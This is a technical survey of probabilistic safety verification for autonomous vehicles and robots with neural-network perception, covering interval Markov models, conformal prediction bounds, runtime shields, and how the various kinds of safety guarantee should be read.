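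Engineers may not know the order of conditions in advance. For that case, the researchers look for a set of probability distributions over the safe states that works like an invariant. If the system starts a period with a distribution in the set, its distribution at the end, given that it hasn't failed, must also be in the set, whatever the condition. If the probability of failure per period is at most ε for every distribution in the set, then over k periods in any order it is at most

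1 − (1 − ε)^k

For bright periods only, they proved this with ε = 0.01, which limits the risk over ten periods to 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, ε was 0.306, so the bound is already 84% after five periods. That is too high to support a safety claim, but it gives engineers a reason not to use this system in the dark.

The method also works for conditions other than lighting. In a second case study, a simulated race car used lidar to drive through left turns, right turns and straight segments. With a good start, it failed with probability up to 33.8% over four left turns and 6.9% over four right turns, and never on straights. The researchers suggest the car might be acceptable on a clockwise track but not an anticlockwise one. The result assumes the controller always has the correct segment type.

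### What the probabilities assume

Confusion matrices, like the other data-based methods, need representative test images and an image distribution that stays fixed in use. Splitting the data by lighting removes one source of mismatch, but each new matrix still averages over all other conditions, such as rain and worn paint. Each further split leaves fewer images per matrix.

*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) relaxes DeepDECS's assumption of a fixed distribution. Its method monitors the robot's data at regular intervals. When a measure of change crosses a threshold, the method updates the network, recalculates the error probabilities and chooses new controller settings.

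Discretising the state introduces an error that more images can't remove. TaxiNet's central offset class is 3.2 m wide. A perception error of 20 cm doesn't change the reported class for an aircraft in the middle of it, but can for one that is 1.5 m to the right. The Markov chain gives both aircraft the same probability of appearing off-centre. The scenario-based work explicitly assumes that the condition and the class alone determine the distribution of estimates. Narrower classes would make this assumption more realistic, but the matrices would be larger and each row would have fewer images.

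Finally, the chain draws the error at each step independently of the last one. In the pedestrian example, the factor (12/15)⁹ comes from treating nine classifications of the same person as independent, but a dark coat that causes one misclassification is likely to cause another.

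## Interval models that allow for limited data

TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 images taken with the aircraft pointing left as pointing right, so Păsăreanu and colleagues gave this error a probability of exactly 0 in their Markov chain. If the error did happen, it could end the run, because an aircraft that points left but is classified as centred and pointing right turns further left, past the 35° limit.

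### What a count of zero allows

If the true probability of the error is p and the images are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 2,101 images is (1 − p)^2101. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2101) ≈ 0.0014

At 95% confidence, the data therefore rule out only error rates above 0.14%. At a rate of 0.14%, an aircraft that pointed left for 1,000 images would have a 76% chance of at least one such error, whereas in the Markov chain that chance is zero. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of images, so lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million images without an error of this kind.

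The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any count. At 95% confidence, it excludes only those probabilities under which a count at least as high as the observed one, or a count at least as low, would have less than a 2.5% chance. TaxiNet reported 211 of 1,972 right-pointing images as left-pointing, which gives an interval from about 9.4% to 12.2%. For the zero count, the interval runs from 0 to 0.18%. Its upper limit is slightly higher than before because each end now gets only half of the 5%. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) prefer this interval to the narrower Wilson interval, which can contain the true value less often than its stated confidence, especially when that value is near 0 or 1.

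A matrix needs many intervals, and each has its own chance of missing the true value. The chance that at least one misses is at most the sum of the separate chances, a rule called the union bound. To be 95% confident in all nine heading entries at once, engineers can allow each interval a 0.56% chance of missing. The upper limit for the zero count then rises modestly, from 0.18% to 0.28%.

### The worst probabilities within the intervals

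An interval Markov decision process replaces each transition probability with an interval. It permits any set of probabilities in which each one lies in its interval and those leaving a state add up to 1. The model checker looks for the permitted set with the highest risk of failure:

F_n(s) = max of the sum of p(s') × F_{n−1}(s') over all s'

where the maximum is over the permitted probabilities p.

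Suppose a state has three possible successors:

| Next state | Chance of failing from there | Interval for reaching it | Worst permitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% to 5% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 20% to 30% | 30% |
| C | 2% | 60% to 80% | 65% |

The lower limits add up to 81%, which leaves 19% to distribute. In the worst case, A gets as much of this as possible, then B, and C gets the rest. The risk of failure is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.65 × 0.02 = 6.8%. Filling C first gives the best case, 4.1%. A plain Markov chain with probabilities of 3%, 25% and 72% would give 5.4%, without showing how uncertain that figure is.

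The model also has to allow for the size of its cells, because two cars at opposite ends of the same cell can receive the same command and end up in different cells. The model therefore lists every cell that some car in the starting cell could reach, and the model checker assumes the car ends up in the most dangerous one.

### When perception varies inside a cell

A confidence interval describes the average detection rate in a cell, but a detector may work much better at one end of the cell than at the other. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, account for this variation as well as for limited data. In their main setting, perception only reports whether it detects an obstacle. They build the model in three steps:

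1. They divide the states into cells, either of equal size or with equal numbers of images.
2. They compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each cell. If the whole model may be wrong with probability α, each of the N cells gets α/N.
3. They fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the detection data from all cells. In each cell, they take the difference δ between the curve's highest and lowest values and extend the interval by δ at both ends.

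If the detection probability varies by at most δ inside a cell, it is within δ of the cell's average at every position. An interval that contains the average, extended by δ at both ends, therefore contains the probability at every position.

Their synthetic detector shows why the third step matters. It detects an obstacle with probability 62% at 30 m, 50% at 35 m and 38% at 40 m. With 10,000 images spread evenly over a single cell from 30 to 40 m, the confidence interval would be about 49% to 51%, which is right for the cell's average but wrong for a car at 40 m. The third step extends the interval by δ, here 24.5 percentage points, to about 25% to 75%. The extended interval contains every true value but is twice as wide as necessary.

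Smaller cells reduce δ but contain fewer images each. With the same 10,000 images and 1 m cells, the cell around 35 m has a δ of 2.5 points and a sampling uncertainty of about 3 points, so the interval extends less than 6 points on either side of the average. With 10 cm cells, δ is close to zero, but the sampling uncertainty is 10 points because each cell has only 100 images.

Cleaveland and colleagues combine this perception model with a model of the car and controller that includes every possible move. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − α,

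P_min ≤ P_true ≤ P_max

where P_true is the real system's probability of staying safe, and P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest values the model checker finds.

The theorem assumes that the true detection probability varies no more within a cell than the fitted curve does. A logistic curve in distance alone is monotonic, so it would miss a failure at 20 m caused by a reflection if the detector works at 15 m and 25 m. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their experiments and leave its theory to future work. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri and Soudjani (2026) prove finite-sample guarantees that hold uniformly over each region, but for learned models of a system's motion rather than its perception.

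Errors that never appear in the data also cause a technical problem. The model-checking algorithms that Cleaveland and colleagues use require the interval for every possible transition to start above zero, so that the set of possible transitions is fixed, but a Clopper-Pearson interval for an unobserved error starts at exactly zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for some systems, enough samples give every transition either a probability of exactly zero or an interval that excludes zero. That work also models motion instead of perception.

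### The emergency-braking tests

Cleaveland and colleagues tested their method on a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s from 50 m away. If the detector finds the obstacle, the controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking, depending on the distance and speed. If the detector misses it, the car doesn't brake. The car must always stay more than 5 m from the obstacle.

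With the synthetic detector, the researchers knew the true detection probabilities. The full method's range contained the actual safety probability for every cell size they tried. Without the extension by δ, the range contained it only for very small cells. The point-estimate model gave similar results, with narrower ranges. Confidence intervals directly from the logistic regression did very well, but only because the synthetic detector was itself a logistic curve.

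The more realistic test used YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The researchers collected 181,000 labelled detection results from 500 drives at a constant 6 m/s. They then ran the braking system 500 times, and the car crashed in 330 of those runs. The actual safety probability was about 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 38%.

| Perception model | Did its range contain the measured safety probability? |
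|---|---|
| Full method | Yes, for every cell size |
| Confidence intervals without the extension | Only for small cells |
| Point estimates | Never |
| Logistic regression's own intervals | Not for small cells |

Confidence intervals mattered most when cells were small, and the extension mattered most when they were large. The resulting range of possible safety probabilities is wide, especially with large cells. Some of this width is unnecessary, since 70% of the calculated extension was enough in the synthetic test, but the theorem applies only to the full extension.

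The CARLA intervals may also be too narrow because consecutive images from a drive look almost the same, a problem the theorem doesn't cover. The 181,000 results come from only 500 drives, and a 5 m cell contains roughly nine images from each drive. If all nine succeeded or failed together, the cell would hold only 500 independent results instead of about 4,300, and its confidence interval should be about three times as wide.

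### Two levels of probability

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* builds a similar interval model, then measures how well it fits a new environment. The guarantee for the original environment has one probability inside another:

Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs (the system is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability concerns the system's runs. If 1 − β is 0.9, at least nine runs in ten are safe. The outer probability concerns the images used to build the model. If α is 0.05, at most one dataset in 20 would, by chance, produce intervals that don't contain the true probabilities. In that case the nine-in-ten figure may be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't limit by how much. More images can narrow the intervals and raise the proven bound, but they don't make the system safer.

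This guarantee doesn't carry over to different conditions. In the bright images used in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, TaxiNet misclassified a centred, straight aircraft as left-pointing 44 times and classified it correctly 964 times. An error-rate interval built from these counts would be far below the error rate in the dark.

The unified method collects labelled data in the new environment and calculates how likely the error probabilities there are to lie within the old intervals. For each cell, it starts with a Dirichlet distribution that treats all sets of probabilities as equally likely, then updates it with the new counts. It then draws many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution. The share that lies within the old intervals is the confidence 1 − γ for that cell.

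Suppose the old interval for the probability of a missed detection is 5% to 15%. If the new environment produces 10 misses in 100 images, the confidence that its true miss rate lies in that interval is 89%. If it produces 25 misses, the confidence falls to 0.3%. Here the outer probability is a degree of belief about one environment, given the new data, rather than the frequency with which datasets give a wrong interval.

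A smaller α widens the intervals, which makes a new environment more likely to fit within them but also includes worse probabilities in the model checker's analysis. Engineers can therefore choose between a strong safety claim that may not apply to the new environment and a weaker one that probably does.

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint whose position it estimates with random errors. They collected 200 estimates in each of 576 cells. The interval model guaranteed a success probability of only 58%, although all 1,000 simulated runs in each of four test sets succeeded. In a separate comparison, reducing the cell width from one unit to half a unit raised the guarantee from 3.6% to 99.98%. The 99.98% figure is hard to reconcile with the main results, where half-unit cells gave between 69% and 84%.

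The four test sets from the original environment received confidences of 65% to 78%. Ten environments with a constant bias in the estimates all received 0%. The confidences separated the two groups cleanly, but the test was easy because even the mildest bias cut the success rate to about 50%. The researchers left out smaller biases because they could not clearly label those environments as inside or outside the model.

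The second test used a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill and estimates its position from noisy images. The method proved a 99.91% chance of reaching the top from two starting states, but in both the car was already close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed.

Some details of the method are too weak for its theorems. The printed algorithm divides α among the possible estimates in a cell but not among the cells. With 1,008 cells in the hill-climbing test and α = 0.05, about 50 cells could have a wrong interval. The algorithm also computes intervals only for estimates that appear in the data, which, taken literally, brings back the zero-count problem.

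The confidence for the new environment has a similar gap. The reported figure is the median over all cells, so almost half the cells could fit badly without changing it, including those where errors are most dangerous. Even the lowest confidence among the cells would be too high, because the theorem requires all cells to fit at once. If 576 cells each had an independent 99% chance of fitting, the chance that all of them did would be 0.3%.

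The conference abstract of *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* mentions both offline and online validation, but the full paper develops only offline validation. Running the same check during operation would require the true state for each new image, which a vehicle normally doesn't have.

### Using the intervals while the system runs

Scarbro and Mangal use perception intervals in a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions during operation. The shield can't observe the true state, so it estimates the probability of each state from the perception outputs so far. Because perception's error probabilities are uncertain, it keeps a range of probabilities for each state.

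In their small example, a system is in state 1 with probability between 40% and 60%, and otherwise in state 2. Perception then gives an output that has a probability of 70% to 90% in state 1 and 20% to 40% in state 2. The lowest possible probability of state 1 is now

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%

and the highest is 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires 50% certainty allows it and one that requires 60% blocks it.

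The guarantee again has two levels. With a chosen probability over the datasets, a run of H steps is safe with probability at least (βγ)^H. Here β is the certainty the shield requires, and γ is the chance that an action safe in the true state keeps the system in its safe set. Even with β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the bound for 20 steps is only 36%.

In simulations of TaxiNet, 25.5% of runs failed with the interval shield, compared with 35.5% with a shield that used point estimates. The interval shield got stuck more often, blocking every available action at some point in 21.5% of runs, compared with 15.5%. When the researchers searched the intervals for the error probabilities that caused the most failures, the interval shield still had fewer failures (27% against 37.5%), but it got stuck in 34.5% of runs, compared with 14%. In this test, it therefore completed fewer runs safely than the point-estimate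 shield.

These results apply to models with a finite number of states. Scarbro and Mangal leave the error from dividing a continuous state into cells to a separate analysis. Their method was practical for models with 16 and 50 states but not for those with 82 and 344. For the larger models, they used a faster version that samples possible probabilities instead of bounding them all, but this version has no proof of safety.

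## Conformal prediction bounds on perception error

The confidence intervals for YOLO11 in CARLA treat each image as an independent case. Conformal prediction can instead treat each drive as a single case. It uses the errors from past cases to compute a bound on the error in a new case that holds with a chosen probability, without assuming anything about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

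### Ranking the errors

Split conformal prediction starts with a trained network and N calibration cases that played no part in its training. To find a bound that a new error exceeds with probability at most α, engineers measure the error in each case, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one with rank

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error.

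If the new error and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It lies within the bound if its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95%. In general, the probability is at least k/(N + 1), which is never less than 1 − α. The argument also holds for an inaccurate network, but the bound will be large.

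If k is greater than N, no measured error has that rank and the only valid bound is infinity. A finite bound therefore needs

N ≥ (1 − α)/α

which is 19 cases for α = 0.05 and 999 for α = 0.001.

With 19 cases, the bound is the largest error among them. New errors stay within the bound 95% of the time on average over all the sets of 19 cases that engineers might have collected, but the rate for a particular set can be lower. For about one set in 100, it is less than 79%. Larger sets reduce this variation.

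### Frames and whole drives

The frames of one drive are not exchangeable. If a car drives towards a setting sun, its perception errors may grow during the drive, so the last frame is more likely than the first to have the largest error. The error on the 100th frame may then exceed a bound computed from the first 99.

Whole drives can be exchangeable even when the errors within each drive depend strongly on each other. If engineers draw a new starting position, road and weather for every drive from the same distribution and never change the software, every order of the drives is equally likely.

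A safety proof needs a bound on every error in a drive. For a drive of 100 steps and α = 0.05, one option is to compute a separate bound for each step and combine them with the union bound. Each bound may then fail with probability at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005, and a finite bound requires at least 0.9995/0.0005 = 1,999 calibration drives.

The other option is to score each drive by its largest error and apply the ranking rule to these scores. If the largest error in a new drive is within the bound, so are the other 99. This needs only 19 drives, regardless of their length.

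Suppose this gives a bound of 0.6 m for the small lane keeper. The car stays in its lane as long as no error exceeds 1 m, so a new drive is safe from start to finish with probability at least 95%.

However, one difficult moment sets the bound for the whole drive. If errors reach 0.6 m only in the first second, the proof has to allow for 0.6 m at every later step. In 2024 Matthew Cleaveland, Insup Lee and others reduced this overestimate by multiplying the error at each step by a weight before taking the maximum. Steps with small errors get large weights and therefore tighter bounds.

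### Bounds that depend on the state

Bounds that vary with time work poorly when errors depend mainly on the car's position. Two cars may reach the same difficult corner at different times, so a time-based bound has to be loose whenever either could be there. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes the bound depend on the car's state instead.

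One method divides the states into M regions. A drive's score in each region is its largest error there. For each region, the ranking rule gives a bound that a new drive exceeds with probability at most α/M. By the union bound, a new drive stays within the bounds in all regions with probability at least 1 − α. With seven regions and α = 0.05, each region needs at least 139 drives that visit it, compared with 1,999 drives for bounding 100 steps separately.

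For the small car, this can produce a statistical version of the contract that allowed errors of 1.5 m near the lane centre and 0.5 m elsewhere.

The boundaries between regions matter, so an algorithm searches for good ones. In the later version by Geng and colleagues, it minimises

sum of γ^t × w × η over all calibration samples

where η is the bound in the sample's region, w is the number of samples in that region, t is the time step, and γ is slightly below 1. Bounds in frequently visited regions count most, as do those that apply early in a run, because early errors have more time to enlarge the reachable set.

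The search uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 1,000 random ways of dividing up the states. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half, replaces the rest with combinations of the ones it kept, and shifts some cuts at random. The drives used to choose the cuts can't also be used to set the final bounds, because the cuts would already be fitted to those drives and a new drive would no longer be exchangeable with them.

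Waite and colleagues gave every region the same chance of a miss, whereas Geng and colleagues let the algorithm divide α unevenly, such as 4% for one region and 1% for another. A larger share of α lowers a region's rank k, which tightens its bound considerably if its errors are widely spread but has little effect if they are similar. The guarantee for the whole run is unchanged because the shares still add up to α.

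The bounds are then given to Verisig, a tool that computes reachable sets. At each step, Verisig considers every estimate within η of the true value, where η is the bound for the current region. All the errors in a run lie within their bounds with probability at least 95%, so the reachable sets contain the whole run with at least that probability.

### Mountain Car and the racing car

Both groups tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must first roll up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. A network estimates the car's position from an image, while the controller receives the true speed. The researchers blurred the images in a way the network had not seen in training.

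Geng and colleagues added a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to take a corner. For each test they collected 4,000 runs and held out half to check the bounds. The table compares the state-based and time-based versions that gave the smallest reachable sets.

| | State-based | Time-based |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width of the sets over 90 steps | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Mountain Car: widest set | 0.115 | 0.177 |
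| Mountain Car: new runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: total area of the sets over 50 steps | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: guaranteed distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: new runs within the error bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

The figures slightly below 95% don't contradict the theorem, since chance alone can shift them by about a percentage point with this many runs.

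For Mountain Car, the state-based sets are 21% smaller in total than the time-based ones, but only with enough well-placed regions. With two or three regions, they are larger than the best time-based sets. Earlier tests by Waite and colleagues covered a narrower range of starting positions. In those tests, the widest set measured 0.115 with seven optimised regions and 0.225 with the time-based method. With regions of equal size, the widest set grew from 0.230 to 0.520 when the number of regions rose from four to five, presumably because the boundaries between regions fell in worse places.

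The racing result is much weaker. The difference in area is 0.5%, although Geng and colleagues describe their sets as significantly smaller in both tests. Only one of their 12 state-based versions had a smaller area than the best time-based version. The guaranteed distance from the walls improved more consistently, but only by about a centimetre.

### Merging the branches

The long computing times come mainly from branching. If a reachable set extends across two regions, the tool has to continue with each region's error bound separately. The racing car example adds more branching because its controller always steers fully left or fully right, so the tool has to follow both commands whenever the set of possible estimates includes both signs. If this happened at every step, ten steps would produce 1,024 branches.

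Many of these branches overlap. Waite and colleagues removed a branch when it lay entirely inside another, which cut the average time with seven regions from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without enlarging the sets. Geng and colleagues also merge branches that only partly overlap. When the number of branches exceeds a limit, they group those whose sets have nearby midpoints and enclose each group in one larger set. The guarantee still holds because each larger set contains every branch in its group, but these sets may include states that no branch could reach.

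| Most branches allowed per step | Total area | Guaranteed distance from the walls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109 hours |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 213 hours |

Allowing more than 100 branches doesn't improve the guaranteed distance. The car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, before most of the branching happens. Engineers who care only about collisions could therefore stop at 100 branches and save half the time.

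### When the controller changes

These guarantees hold only for the controller that produced the calibration drives. Suppose the small car's controller keeps it near the lane centre, where perception is accurate, and the calibration drives give a bound of 0.3 m. Engineers then retune the controller to move the car 0.8 m to one side when passing cyclists. If perception errors reach 1.2 m there, the 0.3 m bound no longer holds, even though the camera, the network and the roads are the same. The new drives aren't exchangeable with the old ones because the car visits different states.

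Using the bound in the controller can cause the same problem. If the controller allows for a 30 cm error in the obstacle detector, the robot will keep further from obstacles and so see them from new angles, where the detector may be worse. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this closed-loop distribution shift in *Perceive With Confidence*.

Waite, Geng and their colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating with the controller they intend to deploy and using the bounds only in the proof, so the bounds can't affect how the car drives. Any change to the controller therefore requires new calibration drives and a new proof. The researchers leave calibration with data from a different controller to future work.

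### A bound at every state

If a bound holds in every state, it no longer matters which states the controller visits. Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, cover the states with a grid and take many noisy sensor readings at each grid point. The ranking rule gives a bound for each point. If every state is within a distance r of a grid point, then in any state, with probability at least 1 − α,

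error ≤ largest grid bound + (L_p × L_q + 1) × r

Here L_p limits how fast the sensor reading changes as the car moves, and L_q limits how fast the estimate changes with the reading. If the largest grid bound is 0.30 m, L_p × L_q is 4, and r is 0.02 m, the bound for all states is 0.40 m.

The calibration no longer depends on the controller, but the method now assumes that L_p and L_q, like the slope in the work of Dean and colleagues, hold between the samples. For lidar, L_p may not exist, because the measured distance can jump to a much larger value when a ray just misses a corner. Yang and colleagues estimated the constants by sampling.

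They then used the bound in a measurement-robust barrier function, which keeps a safety margin for the error. Between readings, the controller holds its command until the car could have moved far enough to use up the rest of the margin. In simulation, a small car with lidar drove along a corridor 1.5 m wide and around a corner. It stayed safe in 93 of 100 runs of 30 seconds, compared with 16 for an ordinary barrier function that treated each estimate as correct.

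The evidence for safety comes from the simulation itself, because the theorem's guarantee is too weak to explain the 93%. Yang and colleagues set α to 0.25, so the guaranteed probability of safety over m control intervals is 0.75^m, which falls below 1% after 17 intervals. The error bound was 0.34 and the total margin 0.35, which leaves 0.01. At the car's top speed, that limits each interval to at most a hundredth of a second, so a 30-second run has about 3,000 intervals or more. The guaranteed probability for a whole run is therefore practically zero.

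*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) also uses a guarantee for each observation. The perception module outputs a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and a shield restricts the system's actions according to that set. The example is an aircraft on a taxiway. The paper also proves a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, but for existing shields that assume perfect perception.

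### Scoring whole rooms

Dixit and colleagues obtain a guarantee for a whole run by treating each room as one calibration case. Their robot walks through rooms it has never seen, and the pretrained network 3DETR draws boxes around the chairs it detects. If a box is too small, the planner may send the robot into a chair.

A room's score is the smallest amount by which every box must grow on each side for the boxes to contain all the chairs visible from each sampled position. The score doesn't depend on the robot's route, so changing the planner doesn't invalidate it. The researchers calibrated with 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m by 8 m with one to five chairs, and sampled the same 2,000 positions in every room.

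The boxes had to be large enough in at least 85% of new rooms. To reduce the risk from an unlucky calibration set, this guarantee also had to hold with 99% probability over the choice of the 400 calibration rooms. That means using roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. The boxes needed to grow by about 0.75 m on each side.

Adding 0.75 m around every chair could easily block a passage, but the robot can recover much of the space as it moves. In a room where the guarantee holds, the enlarged boxes from every sampled robot position all contain the chairs. A chair must therefore lie where the boxes from all the views overlap. This overlap shrinks with each new view, and the robot can treat everything else it has seen as free.

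The researchers compared this with a calibration that averages errors over positions as well as rooms, which enlarged the boxes by only 5 cm. In 100 new simulated rooms, they also tested a planner that gave ten times as much weight to the remaining distance to the goal:

| Calibration and planner | Runs with a chair marked as free space | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged errors, original planner | 54% | 14% |
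| Averaged errors, changed planner | 64% | 2% |
| Worst error in each room, original planner | 0% | 0% |
| Worst error in each room, changed planner | 2% | 0% |

With the worst-error calibration, the robot marked part of a chair as free space in no runs with the original planner and in 2% with the changed one, well below the permitted 15%. With averaged errors, it made this mistake in more than half the runs. Collisions became rarer with the changed planner even though these mistakes became more common, so the comparison is better evidence for the claim about detection than for one about collisions.

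Dixit and colleagues then tested a four-legged robot in 30 real rooms. It avoided collisions in 27 of them with the worst-error calibration, but collided in half with the averaged calibration. The first result is encouraging, but 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The real rooms had four to eight chairs and the calibration rooms had one to five, so the two sets weren't exchangeable. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, suggests robust conformal prediction, which widens the bound to allow for a limited difference between simulation and reality.

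The sampled positions leave another gap, because the robot also takes images between them. The method assumes that obstacles don't move, too.

Having only 400 rooms also limits how much engineers can improve the detector. Dixit and colleagues used some of the rooms to retrain the network and the rest to calibrate it. With 200 rooms for each, the boxes grew by 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of runs. With 300 for retraining and 100 for calibration, the boxes grew by 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in only 76% of runs. With only 100 calibration rooms, engineers must use about the 94th smallest score to meet the 99% requirement, and that score depends on a handful of unusually difficult rooms.

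### Allowing for a limited change

A bound that covers every state can be very loose. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead account for how much the controller changes. Most of them are for predicting how other vehicles or robots will move, but the same problem arises because those vehicles and robots react to the controller.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds an allowance to the old bound at each update:

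new bound = old bound + β × largest change in the controller's output

where β limits how much a change in the controller can increase a run's score. If the old bound is 0.4 m, β is 0.5 and no command changes by more than 0.2, the new bound is 0.5 m. Engineers can then collect runs with the new controller, recalibrate, and make another small change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same idea to controllers based on barrier and Lyapunov functions.

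β is hard to find. With a camera in the loop, it would have to cover how much the perception error can change when the car visits slightly different states, which is the same slope that Dean and colleagues had to estimate. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) calibrates separately in small regions and assumes that the error distribution changes little within each one.

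Another approach is to find a bound that remains correct after the controller starts using it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) starts with a controller that keeps no extra margin, measures its errors, and uses the resulting bound as the new margin. The other agents then behave differently, which changes the errors. Suppose the measured bound is always 0.3 m plus half the current margin. Repeated calibration then gives margins of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525 m, approaching 0.6 m, where the margin equals the bound. If the bound were instead 0.3 m plus 1.2 times the margin, the margins would grow without limit. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this kind of iterative calibration converges only under a condition that limits how strongly the bound depends on the margin, and that it doesn't guarantee coverage after each update.

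Engineers could also reuse the old drives with different weights. If the new controller visits a situation twice as often as the old one, errors from that situation count double. The weights depend on the ratio between the new and old probabilities, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which starts from a controller already known to be safe, explains that this ratio is difficult to calculate when the data have many dimensions. Reweighting also can't help with states the old controller never visited.

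Adaptive methods adjust the bound during operation, widening it after a miss and narrowing it after a run of successes. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies adaptive calibration to perception in teams of robots. Guarantees for adaptive methods typically cover the average miss rate over a long time. A 5% rate over 2,000 estimates permits 100 misses, and at 20 estimates a second, all of them could occur within five seconds.

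## Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees compared

A long-run miss rate of 5% and a proof that 95% of drives are safe can both end up in a summary as "95% safe", although a 5% miss rate allows misses in every drive. Results about perception errors take four main forms, and it is easy to read one as another. For the small lane keeper, which is safe while its offset is at most 1 m, they are:

- Worst-case guarantee: for every starting state in the invariant R, and every sequence of permitted errors, the car is in its lane at every step.
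- Per-drive guarantee: for a drive that comes at random from a fixed distribution, the probability that the car is in its lane at every step is at least p.
- Per-frame guarantee: for every step t, the probability that the error at step t is at most η is at least 1 − α.
- Confidence guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of test data, the data yield a number p̂ that is no higher than the true probability of a safe drive.

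In symbols, with "safe(t)" for a car that is in its lane at step t:

- worst-case: ∀ x₀ ∈ R, ∀ permitted e₀, e₁, …, ∀ t: safe(t)
- per-drive: Pr over drives [ ∀ t: safe(t) ] ≥ p
- per-frame: ∀ t: Pr [ ‖e_t‖ ≤ η ] ≥ 1 − α
- confidence: Pr over datasets [ Pr over drives (∀ t: safe(t)) ≥ p̂ ] ≥ 1 − δ

The per-drive guarantee puts "for every t" inside the probability, so a drive with even one bad step counts as a failure. The per-frame guarantee puts it outside and bounds the chance of a miss at each step separately. It also covers only the error, so engineers need a separate proof to derive the car's safety from it.

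Miao and colleagues' contracts give a worst-case guarantee, and Geng and colleagues' whole-drive bounds give a per-drive guarantee. Yang and colleagues bound the error in each state separately, which works like a per-frame guarantee. Cleaveland and colleagues give a confidence guarantee, because their interval for the safety probability can be wrong if the dataset happens to be unrepresentative.

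### Mistaking frames for drives

Suppose a lane detector satisfies its contract in 99.9% of frames. At 10 frames a second, it processes 36,000 frames an hour, so we should expect 36 violations an hour, or one every 100 seconds on average.

The per-frame violation rate doesn't determine what share of hours pass without a violation. For example, two detectors might each process 36,000 frames an hour and violate the contract in 0.1% of frames, an average of 36 violations an hour. If the first detector's violations are independent across frames, the chance of an hour without one is 0.999^36,000, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the second detector violates the contract in every frame of one hour in a thousand and never otherwise, 99.9% of its hours have no violations.

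To guarantee that 95% of hours are free of violations, regardless of how the violations cluster, engineers need a per-frame violation rate below 0.05/36,000, or about 1.4 in a million.

### Mistaking confidence for safety

Suppose a car completes 300 independent test drives without leaving its lane. If its probability of staying in its lane on each drive were below 99%, the chance of this result would be less than 5%, since 0.99^300 is about 0.049. Engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the car has at least a 99% chance of staying in its lane on each drive.

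The same 300 drives also support the claim, with 99.8% confidence, that at least 98% of drives are safe. The 99.8% describes how much to trust the test, and the car may still fail in as many as one drive in 50.

### How many drives a rare failure takes

The calculation for TaxiNet's zero count also works for whole drives, if they are independent. To show that the failure rate is below q with confidence 1 − δ, engineers need about

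n = ln(1/δ) / q

failure-free drives. At 95% confidence this is roughly 3/q, so a rate below one in a million takes about three million drives. If each lasts half an hour, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 625 days.

Raising the confidence level lengthens the test much less than lowering the target failure rate tenfold. At 99% confidence, the test takes 4.6 million drives, whereas a target of one failure in ten million takes 30 million even at 95%. Allowing for failures during the test also lengthens it, to 4.7 million drives if one failure is allowed and 6.3 million if two are.

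A car that fails once in two million drives on average is twice as safe as the target requires, but it has only a 22% chance of passing such a test, which requires three million drives without a failure.

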